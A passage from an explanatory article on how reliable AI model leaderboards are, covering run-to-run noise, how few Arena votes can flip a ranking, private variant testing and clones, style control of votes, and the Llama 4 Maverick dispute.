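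The tiers are less certain than the adjustments. Problems from the same software project may be hard or easy for similar reasons, in which case the tasks aren't independent, as the analysis assumed. When Xu and colleagues let all the problems from one project vary together, the first-place adjustment hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Because there were only 12 projects, they treat this analysis as a stress test.

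### Luck in a single run

Xu and colleagues use one published set of results and don't consider how much the scores would change if the models were tested again. The change can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Even with the models set to avoid random word choices, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points, nearly twice the median record increase of 2025. According to a study described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a real improvement of two points on this benchmark, and about 36 to detect one point.

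Scores also depend on the computers used to run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another coding test, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The leaders on such tests are often only a few points apart. A difference in setup can affect a whole run, so redrawing tasks from that run wouldn't reveal it. Adding more tasks wouldn't remove the difference or fix faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related test, are broken.

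### How few votes can decide first place

Luck also affects rankings based on votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top of a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models and deletes the most influential votes. It then refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed.

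In a collection of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting just two moved one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because, in fitting the Bradley-Terry model, each vote affects a model's estimated strength in proportion to how far the result differs from the predicted probability. A loss counts as 0.5 against an equal opponent and 0.95 against one that the model should beat 95% of the time.

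Changing the leader in other collections required deleting more votes, but still only 28 of 29,845 on questions about images and 61 of 24,469 on answers that used web search. MT-bench, where experts had judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was the most robust, requiring the deletion of 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain this. MT-bench also had only six models, so the gaps between their scores may have been larger.

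These are worst cases. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing, so the result matters most to someone trying to manipulate the list. Huang and colleagues also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a ranking of the American professional league, yet few people would conclude that basketball results are no guide to which teams are good. Deleting two votes could change the top model because the leaders were practically tied. A model with 4,000 votes against equal opponents would win about 2,000 of them, give or take 32 by chance, so a lead that depends on two votes could easily be due to chance.

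### Why competition makes luck matter more

Luck, like unequal gaming ability in the earlier worked example, decides the order of a ranking more often when the real differences in quality are smaller. If those differences halve while luck stays the same, the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen models is really better can fall from 85% to 75%. Competition can therefore make a ranking less informative just by making the models more similar in quality.

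Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model how this might happen. Each of N developers decides how much to invest in several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding. Developer i's payoff is its average win rate against the others, minus the cost of its investment:

uᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ P(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(xᵢ)

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's level in capability k, and wₖ is the weight of that capability in the comparison. P turns a difference in level into a chance of winning, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and c(xᵢ) is the cost of the developer's total investment.

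An improvement raises a model's win rate most against close rivals. On Arena's scale, ten extra points raise the win rate by 1.4 percentage points against an equal opponent but by only 0.5 against one 400 points behind. Investment also has diminishing returns, so a leader gains less from each additional unit. The gaps between developers close over time if those who are behind can improve at a rate proportional to their gap and competition gives them reason to. But Raman and colleagues don't claim this must happen. Gaps can persist if some developers invest much more than others or have a lasting technical advantage.

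AI systems at equal levels can also have different strengths. In the model, developers with similar technology tend to end up with similar strengths, but if one can easily improve its system's coding and another its system's writing, each may keep its own specialty.

Raman and colleagues compared these possibilities with Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, for 422 models in eight categories of prompt. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so the gaps didn't shrink just because the same few companies released more models.

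Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. When a developer replaced its best model, the new model gained about 4.8 points more in a category for every extra 10 points the old one had been behind. Luck alone could produce this pattern, because a model with an unlucky rating looks further behind than it is, and its successor seems to improve more. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues randomly split 116,257 Arena votes in half and rated the same models on each half. Luck produced about 1 point of false improvement for every 10 points of deficit, too little to explain the 4.8.

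In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models did better than their overall strength would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, did consistently better than predicted in creative writing. In most of the other combinations, the difference fluctuated around zero. Overall specialization rose at first but has since declined.

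Usage also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration of use. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and software chooses the model for some of its requests. Raman and colleagues also don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Shared research methods could have brought developers closer together even without rankings.

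When the top models score close together, ranking them reliably takes more evidence. If the gaps between models halve, Arena needs about four times as many votes per model to keep the order equally reliable. A voting site can collect more votes, but a fixed test of 500 tasks can't grow. New entries make the problem worse because each one is another chance for a lucky score.

### Is a near-tie lost information?

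If two models are equally good, a list that puts one first and the other second shows a difference that doesn't exist. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) avoids this by defining true rank so that both models get rank 1. In practice, nobody can confirm that two models are exactly equal, so *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats their order as unresolved whenever the confidence interval for their difference includes zero.

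When a ranking can't separate two models, either they are known to be close or there is too little evidence to tell. The width of the interval around the gap between their scores shows which. Arena's top two models on 18 November 2026 were four points apart, with a combined margin of error of about 11 points, so the true gap was probably between −7 and 15 points. That corresponds to a win rate between 49% and 52% for the higher-ranked model. The votes didn't establish which model voters preferred, but they showed quite precisely that voters liked the two about equally. On Tau2 Airline, by contrast, five of the seven models share the top tier after only 50 tasks, so larger differences between them could easily have gone undetected.

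Someone choosing a model loses little when a ranking puts close rivals in the wrong order. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, two models had true scores of 50% and 50.5% on a test of 500 tasks, and the worse one won 43% of the time. A buyer who always chose the winner would lose 0.5 points in those cases, or about 0.2 points on average. With a larger gap, the buyer loses more from each mistake but makes fewer of them. The average loss in a comparison of this kind peaks at about 0.54 points, when the true gap is around 2.4 points. A ranking can therefore stay useful to a buyer even when the higher-ranked model has only slightly more than a 50% chance of being better. It is less useful to investors or journalists who treat first place as a prize, because they may reward nearly equal models very differently.

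With enough test questions or votes, even a trivial difference can become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every answer as separate evidence, each model had a single clear rank, although some in the middle of the list had nearly the same accuracy. They suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and treating smaller differences as ties. When they tested whether the order would hold for new subjects, however, the ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth.

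A tie in the overall score can also hide differences that matter to particular users. Neuhof and Benjamini could separate the models into several distinct groups on clinical knowledge, but found nearly all of them equivalent on virology. Arena's overall rating averages over whatever its visitors ask, and Huang and colleagues note that common topics include poetry and film recommendations, where taste may decide between two good answers. Models that are tied on such prompts could still differ widely on harder ones.

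## Submitting many variants and manipulating votes

A developer that tests twenty versions of a model in private and publishes only the highest-scoring one has twenty chances at a lucky score, while a rival that enters a single model has one. The private test can also show which version voters like best. If voters recognize quality, choosing the top scorer makes the ranking less accurate only to the extent that its score was lucky. Much of the dispute over private testing on Arena is about how much of the gain comes from luck.

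### Private tests on Arena

Singh and colleagues analyzed 2 million Arena battles, as the site calls its comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The data that Arena released left out its private tests. The researchers therefore collected another 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who had made it. (Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings.)

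Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them. Fourteen private models never gave an answer that identified their maker, and some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Meta ran its tests shortly before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Singh and colleagues report that after testing the 27 private variants, Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

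*The Leaderboard Illusion* concluded that Arena had an unstated policy of letting selected developers test many variants. LMArena denied this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025). It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more models. Its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMArena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

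Cohere competes on Arena, and its research laboratory led the study. But the comparison with OpenAI and xAI is weaker than it looks, because Cohere had never tested private variants before the researchers submitted some for their experiments. LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, so its earlier rules presumably left this unclear. A developer that didn't know about the option couldn't benefit from it, even if LMArena would have allowed it.

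### Two trials with Cohere's models

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and the other scored 1,069, with a similar margin. Four other models ranked between them. (LMArena's reply gives the lower score as 1,054.)

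LMArena objected, correctly, that the two intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 30 points, and two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time. But the objection doesn't refute the researchers' argument that noise alone can move a developer up several places if the developer may choose which score to publish.

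The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with margins of error of about 27 and 21 points, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap has a margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer one version, though the evidence is weak.

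### How much a developer can gain

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more variants. One version of their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants but about 50 from testing 20. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives neither figure.

According to LMArena, the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution around 1,200 points, with a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, so the size of the gain depended on that choice rather than on Arena measurements. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrived.

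Most of the disagreement disappears once the luck in the votes is separated from real differences between variants. For a model that plays n battles against equally strong opponents, the standard deviation of its score from luck alone is

luck = (400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n

With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is 6.3 points. The best of 50 equally good variants will on average score 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 14 points. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that is too high for 50 variants. The two sides' estimates for identical variants therefore differ by only a few points.

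In November 2026, 39 points separated Arena's 1st and 20th models, so a 14-point gain would move a model up about seven places on average in that range. Luck matters more when a model has fewer votes. At 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would score about 25 points too high.

However, luck alone can't produce a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck contributes a standard deviation of 6.3, so the true differences between the variants would have to contribute about 26, because the squares of the two add up to the square of the total. The table shows how the gain from testing 20 variants, with 3,000 votes each, depends on how much the variants really differ.

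| Standard deviation of true strength | Average gain in score from publishing the best of 20 | Part due to luck | Part due to a stronger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 10 points | 22.1 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| 20 points | 39.2 | 3.6 | 35.6 |
| 26 points | 50.0 | 2.8 | 47.2 |

Fresh votes remove the part of the gain due to luck but leave the rest. LMArena was therefore right that selection bias fades and that any large gain has to come from a better model, meaning one that voters prefer. Singh and colleagues were right that some of the gain can last, but calling that part a bias is misleading. If a developer finds and releases a variant 47 points stronger than its average one, the published model really does win that much more often.

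Nobody has published how much the variants of a typical model differ. After allowing for noise, the scores of the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B are consistent with a standard deviation of about 24 points between variants, but one pair is very weak evidence, especially since the two versions had known differences. The claimed gain of 100 points from 10 variants is hard to believe because it would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Two variants of one model would then typically differ by more than Arena's 1st and 20th models do.

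Whether the lasting part is a problem depends on what the reader wants to know. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave one developer a weaker family of models than its rival but let it test several variants, and that developer ranked higher. Voters do prefer the higher-ranked model, so someone choosing between the two published models would be misled only if the variants differed in their appeal to voters and not in quality. But an investor or researcher might wrongly conclude that the first developer had better methods, when the rival had just had no chance to find its own best variant.

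How fast the luck fades depends on which votes Arena counts. If it keeps the votes from the private test, 3,000 new votes halve a 14-point excess, and 27,000 reduce it to 1.4 points. If it counts only votes cast after the selection, the excess disappears at once. Hays and colleagues also point out that private testing gives developers no advantage from luck as long as the platform ranks the released model on new data.

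### Unequal sampling and removal

Singh and colleagues also criticized how Arena divided its battles among models. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8%, or 68 times the share of four leading academic and nonprofit laboratories.

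On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34% of the battles that the researchers sampled. The highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. These daily figures are rough. OpenAI's came from 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, so the true rate could have been about 25% to 44%. The model, GPT-4.5, was also a day old, and LMArena deliberately showed new models more often. An earlier version of its policy gave each model five times the normal sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes. In response to the criticism, LMArena said it also showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

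Showing one model more often than others makes its score more precise, but doesn't in itself raise it. Private variants count as new models too, so a developer that tests many of them takes battles away from public models, whose scores stay uncertain for longer. The developer also collects more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use in training.

Removing models can do more damage to the rankings. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models were getting almost no battles in March and April 2025. By their count, 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open-source models. LMArena corrected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. That figure left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and LMArena put the share at 40.9%.

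Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task to see how removal can distort a ranking. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task, but D beat B 80% of the time on the second. D also did much better against model C on the second task. Voters at first asked mostly for the first task and later switched to the second.

When all four models stayed in, B and C lost many of the later battles against D, which lowered their scores. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B and C avoided those losses and their scores came out too high. D's score came out too low because it reflected only the first task, which was D's weakest. Model A's score was also too low, because A beat D even more often on the second task and missed those wins once D was gone.

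Arena's real prompts have changed too, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Reweighting the battles can correct for how often Arena shows a pair of models, but it can't supply votes on new kinds of prompt for a model that no longer competes. We can't tell from the simulation how large this error is on the real leaderboard, because the researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between the tasks. The error probably affects old models most, and few people are choosing between those today.

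### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table sets them beside LMArena's reply in 2025 and the rules that Arena had in 2026.

| Recommendation | LMArena's position in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't let developers withdraw scores after submitting a model | It publishes scores only for models that are publicly available | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, but nobody can stop the test of a public one |
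| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three per developer at a time | It would state explicitly that every developer may test several | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit except the system's capacity |
| Remove models evenly, taking the weakest 30% of each type (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) | It would explain more clearly how it retires models | Arena can retire models, for example when a newer version exists, with no quota by type |
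| Choose the pairs whose results are most uncertain | It shows the best models more often for the sake of visitors | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| Publish a list of all removed models | It would mark retired models | A public list of models retired from battles |

To account for luck, LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The current rule, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is broader but less exact. Arena now marks the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes, however many variants the developer tested.

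Other rules limit how much of the site private tests can use. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Willison (2025) recorded that Arena had announced policy changes in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference.

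These rules deal better with luck than with unequal opportunity. Readers can see from the preliminary label that a score may be too high, and fresh votes then correct it. Singh and colleagues also wanted developers to disclose how many variants they had tested, but Arena's policy doesn't require this, so a reader can't tell whether a preliminary score is the best of two or the best of fifty. With that number and the number of votes, a reader could use the formula above to calculate the most that luck would add on average. Luck would add that much if the variants were identical, and less if they differed.

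LMArena has argued that private testing is good for its visitors, who get to try new models early and influence which ones developers release. This is a fair argument for allowing the tests, but not for keeping their number secret.

### Copies that compete in public

A ban on withdrawing scores wouldn't remove the advantage of having many entries. Hays and colleagues study a ranking in which every submitted model appears on the public list. A developer can still gain by entering clones (identical or nearly identical copies of a model) because readers mostly notice the developer's best position.

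Suppose ten developers each enter one model, and all ten models are equally good. Each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters ten copies of its model, it owns 10 of the 19 entries. Its chance rises to 53% and each rival's falls to about 5%, even though its model has not improved.

Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. Each clone gets its own votes and so its own luck. A clone also changes the competition for everyone else, which they call the new-competitor effect. A strong clone adds losses to its rivals' records and a weak one adds wins, which shifts the fitted scores. This shift can help or hurt the developer that entered the clone.

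They prove that the lottery-ticket effect is stronger for a model with a reasonable chance of coming first on a list its developer cares about, unless the developer is already almost certain to win there. The list might cover all models, only open-weight ones, or only those below a certain price. The proof applies when there are enough models and enough votes per pair. It also assumes voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the problem doesn't depend on flaws in how people vote.

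To estimate the gain, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They generated artificial votes from those strengths, with as many votes per pair as the real leaderboards had on average, and then added one to five clones of each model in turn.

Some models rose by seven or more places with a single clone. More clones helped, though each added slightly less than the one before. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes, and mostly disappeared for the very best and worst models. A model that nearly always ranks in the top three has little room to rise, while models in the middle have closer scores, so a few lucky points move them past many others. Clones would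 therefore be more likely to distort the middle of a specialized ranking than to put the wrong model at the top of the main one.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method, You-Rank-We-Rank, that removes most of the benefit of clones without having to detect them. Detection would be difficult, since a developer could change a copy slightly and a platform usually can't inspect a proprietary model. Their method instead makes each developer commit to an order in advance:

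1. Each developer submits its models together with its own ranking of them, from best to worst.
2. The platform collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. For each model, the platform looks up its fitted score and the fitted scores of all models that the same developer ranked above it. The lowest of these becomes the model's corrected score.
4. The platform ranks all models by their corrected scores. If two models from one developer tie, the developer's own order decides.

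Suppose a developer enters three copies of a model, ranked A, B, C, and they earn 1,480, 1,495 and 1,470 points from the votes. Under the ordinary method, the developer's best score is 1,495. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, A keeps its 1,480, B drops to 1,480 because A ranks above it, and C stays at 1,470, so the developer's best score is 1,480.

The model the developer ranks first always gets the top score, so the other copies can't raise that score. Since the copies are identical, the developer can't know which one will be lucky, and ranking A first is no better than entering A alone. The method would also lower the score of a truly better model if its developer had ranked it too low.

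Hays and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer can gain only a negligible amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whatever ranking it submits. The small remaining gain comes from the new-competitor effect. In the simulations, this gain averaged about zero, although a few models rose by up to two places.

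If developers rank their models correctly, the method also makes the scores more accurate, or at least never increases the largest error in any score. In simulations with correct rankings, it put fewer pairs of models in the wrong order than the ordinary method did on all six leaderboards. When the researchers added mistakes to the developers' rankings, the method usually remained more accurate, but it lost its advantage when those rankings had roughly as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models on the list.

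This reliance on developers is the main weakness. A developer might not know which of its models voters will prefer, and under the basic method no number of votes would correct a wrong ranking. A developer might also have a reason to misreport its ranking. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight model has a chance of leading a list the developer cares about. If the developer truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the open-weight model's score, so it may do better to rank the open-weight model first.

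Hays and colleagues offer two variants to deal with these problems. One applies the correction only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so votes alone determine their order when the intervals are clearly separate. The other corrects each list separately, such as a list of only open-weight models. With this second variant, a developer that enters each model once has no reason to misreport, even with few votes. However, two models could appear in opposite orders on different lists, which may confuse readers.

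The method doesn't yet suit a site where models arrive every week. A developer could enter one clone, wait for its score, and then add another ranked above it, repeating until one got lucky. The researchers leave this problem for future work. Arena's policy doesn't ask developers to rank their own models. The method also wouldn't stop a developer from testing twenty different variants and ranking the strongest first, because that gain doesn't come from luck.

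### False votes

Dishonest votes can also make a ranking wrong. Someone who recognizes an anonymous model could vote for it regardless of its answers, or vote against its rivals. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena tells developers the codenames of their own test models and when testing begins, which may make such abuse easier. They didn't look for dishonest votes and report no evidence that any developer has cast them.

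Suppose that a model has 3,000 honest votes and has won half of its battles against equally strong opponents. By a rough calculation, about 35 false wins would raise it by 4 points, the gap between Arena's top two models on 18 November 2026. About 380 would raise it by 39 points, enough to go from 20th to 1st on that list. With 30,000 honest votes, it would take ten times as many false wins, so new models, which have fewer votes, are much easier to promote than established ones. The real effort would be greater, because the site chooses which models appear, and most battles wouldn't include the model being promoted.

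Arena's defenses include tests that block automated visitors, limits on votes from one internet address, and software that looks for suspicious voting patterns. These measures make false votes harder to cast, but they can't identify every dishonest voter who behaves like an ordinary visitor. Close rankings are the most vulnerable because a few votes can change the order. In Huang and colleagues' study, deleting two votes could change the leader.

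## Answers that win votes without being better

Honest voters can also put a less useful model first. A visitor to Arena can vote as soon as both answers are on the screen, before running the code, following the advice or checking the facts. Votes measure an answer's appeal, which is its chance of winning the vote. A ranking built from them reflects usefulness, or how well answers serve the person who asked, only while more appealing answers also tend to be more useful.

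### When style is part of quality

One way to separate appeal from usefulness is to ask whether voters would make the same choice after seeing how both answers worked out. A feature is part of an answer's quality if voters would still want it then, and otherwise it only helped the answer win the vote.

Extra length only sometimes makes an answer better. On a mathematics problem, a longer answer may include the working, which lets the reader find a mistake. An answer that is longer because it restates the question wastes the reader's time.

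Formatting also helps only some answers. Numbered steps make long instructions easier to follow but add nothing to a one-line reply. Some differences in formatting also reveal little about the model itself. The data company Scale AI runs a separate voting leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently format their answers and tended to rank lower. A company building a product on o3 could probably fix the formatting by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

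An encouraging tone may keep a nervous beginner going, but praising a business plan with a fatal flaw does harm, and training on users' feedback can make a model more likely to give such praise. Sometimes users even want a rude answer. In Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a study of Arena votes from April 2025, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite answer misses the point.

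For some prompts, winning votes and being better are nearly the same thing. If a voter prefers one of two poems, for example, nothing discovered later is likely to show that the choice was wrong.

### How strongly style affects votes

On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer that was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

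On Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and mildly negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates don't separate the effect of style from that of ability. Chen, Chiang and colleagues began their study because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, so some of the positive answers may have won because they came from better models.

Much besides style affects which answers win votes. The blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features of length, formatting and tone, ignoring what the answers meant. The predictions scored 0.656 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

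### Arena's style control

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, published a ranking that tried to remove the effect of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s))

s = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

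As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each g, called a style coefficient, measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, the calculation starts from

(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

The relative length difference is 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes the features so that their coefficients are comparable.

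The fit estimates the style coefficients and the models' strengths together. It can separate the two because a model's style varies from answer to answer. Even a wordy model sometimes writes the shorter answer, and if it does worse in those battles, the fit attributes the difference to length. The resulting strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalized the features in the usual way, by dividing by their standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Arena points. Between equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. If model A leads model B by 30 points and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, B would lead by about 13 points with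 style held fixed.

The table shows how some ranks changed in 2024. Models could share a rank when the votes didn't separate them.

| Model | All prompts, no control | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
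| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell a long way, and the two Claude models rose. This fit the complaint that prompted the work, that GPT-4o mini ranked higher and Claude lower than people's experience suggested. The match supports the method somewhat, but it is only anecdotal evidence.

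### Does style control remove real quality?

The main objection to style control is that good answers may tend to be long. If voters didn't care about length but rightly valued explanations of reasoning, which are more common in longer answers, the fit could still give length a coefficient of 0.249. Style control would then take points away from the models whose answers explain their reasoning best. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says that step-by-step explanations, for example, may increase both length and quality.

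LMSYS's published coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when it controlled for length. Most of the apparent effect of lists came from answers with lists being longer. Similarly, some of the effect of length may come from thoroughness, which nobody measured.

Scale AI's leaderboard has a similar problem with loading time. When the company controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from 2nd to 7th. But in direct comparisons between Claude models with and without this reasoning, the reasoning helped on the harder prompts, so the control probably removed some real benefit along with any undeserved credit for slowness.

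LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials. Researchers could randomly show voters a short or long version of the same answer and measure how length affects votes. This would settle whether length causes wins. To learn whether the longer answers were better, researchers would also need to know how the answers worked out for the people who used them.

Controls are easier to justify for features that can't be part of quality, such as the side of the screen on which an answer appears. Arena corrects for this in the same way as it does for length and formatting. Since length and formatting may be part of quality, it is best to read the rankings with and without style control together. ChatGPT-4o came first in both, so readers could trust its position without deciding whether length is part of quality. Grok-2 mini's rank depended heavily on that decision.

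Style control also covers only the features that someone has thought of, so a developer could respond by making answers friendlier instead of longer. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and the number of emojis to the controls. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. With style and model strength included together, tone mattered much less than length, with coefficients of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, against 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect of their own.

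### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute about a model tuned to win votes began on 5 April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, which the company attributed to an "experimental chat version". That version reached second place after Meta's 27 private tests, but Meta released a different version for download.

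Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that with style control the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta had misinterpreted its policy and should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

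Meta answered that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimized for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which reports this reply, criticizes the company but notes in its favour that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the site.

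Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in fixed tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and said the uneven quality people were seeing came from outside services that were still setting up the models. But when Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", referring to the published benchmarks in general. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

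Anyone who chose the downloadable Maverick because of the 1,417 points was relying on the experimental version's score. That would have been a problem even if the experimental version had deserved every vote. If a developer gets a score before release and then releases a different model, Arena now removes the score until it can evaluate the released model.

It is harder to tell whether the experimental version's votes were undeserved. It fell only three places after controlling for length and formatting, so those features can't explain most of the gap between 2nd and 32nd. The rest may have come from its tone, which Arena didn't yet control for, or from answers that were better for conversation. The gap in rank also makes the difference in scores look larger than it was. The Decoder notes that many scores were nearly equal, and that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used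 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outsiders couldn't compare the two Mavericks properly because Meta hadn't released the one behind its headline result, as the newsletter Interconnects complained at the time.

### Training on Arena's own data

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer might gain by training on the data that Arena shares. They took a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained three versions that differed only in their training data. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of that data, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

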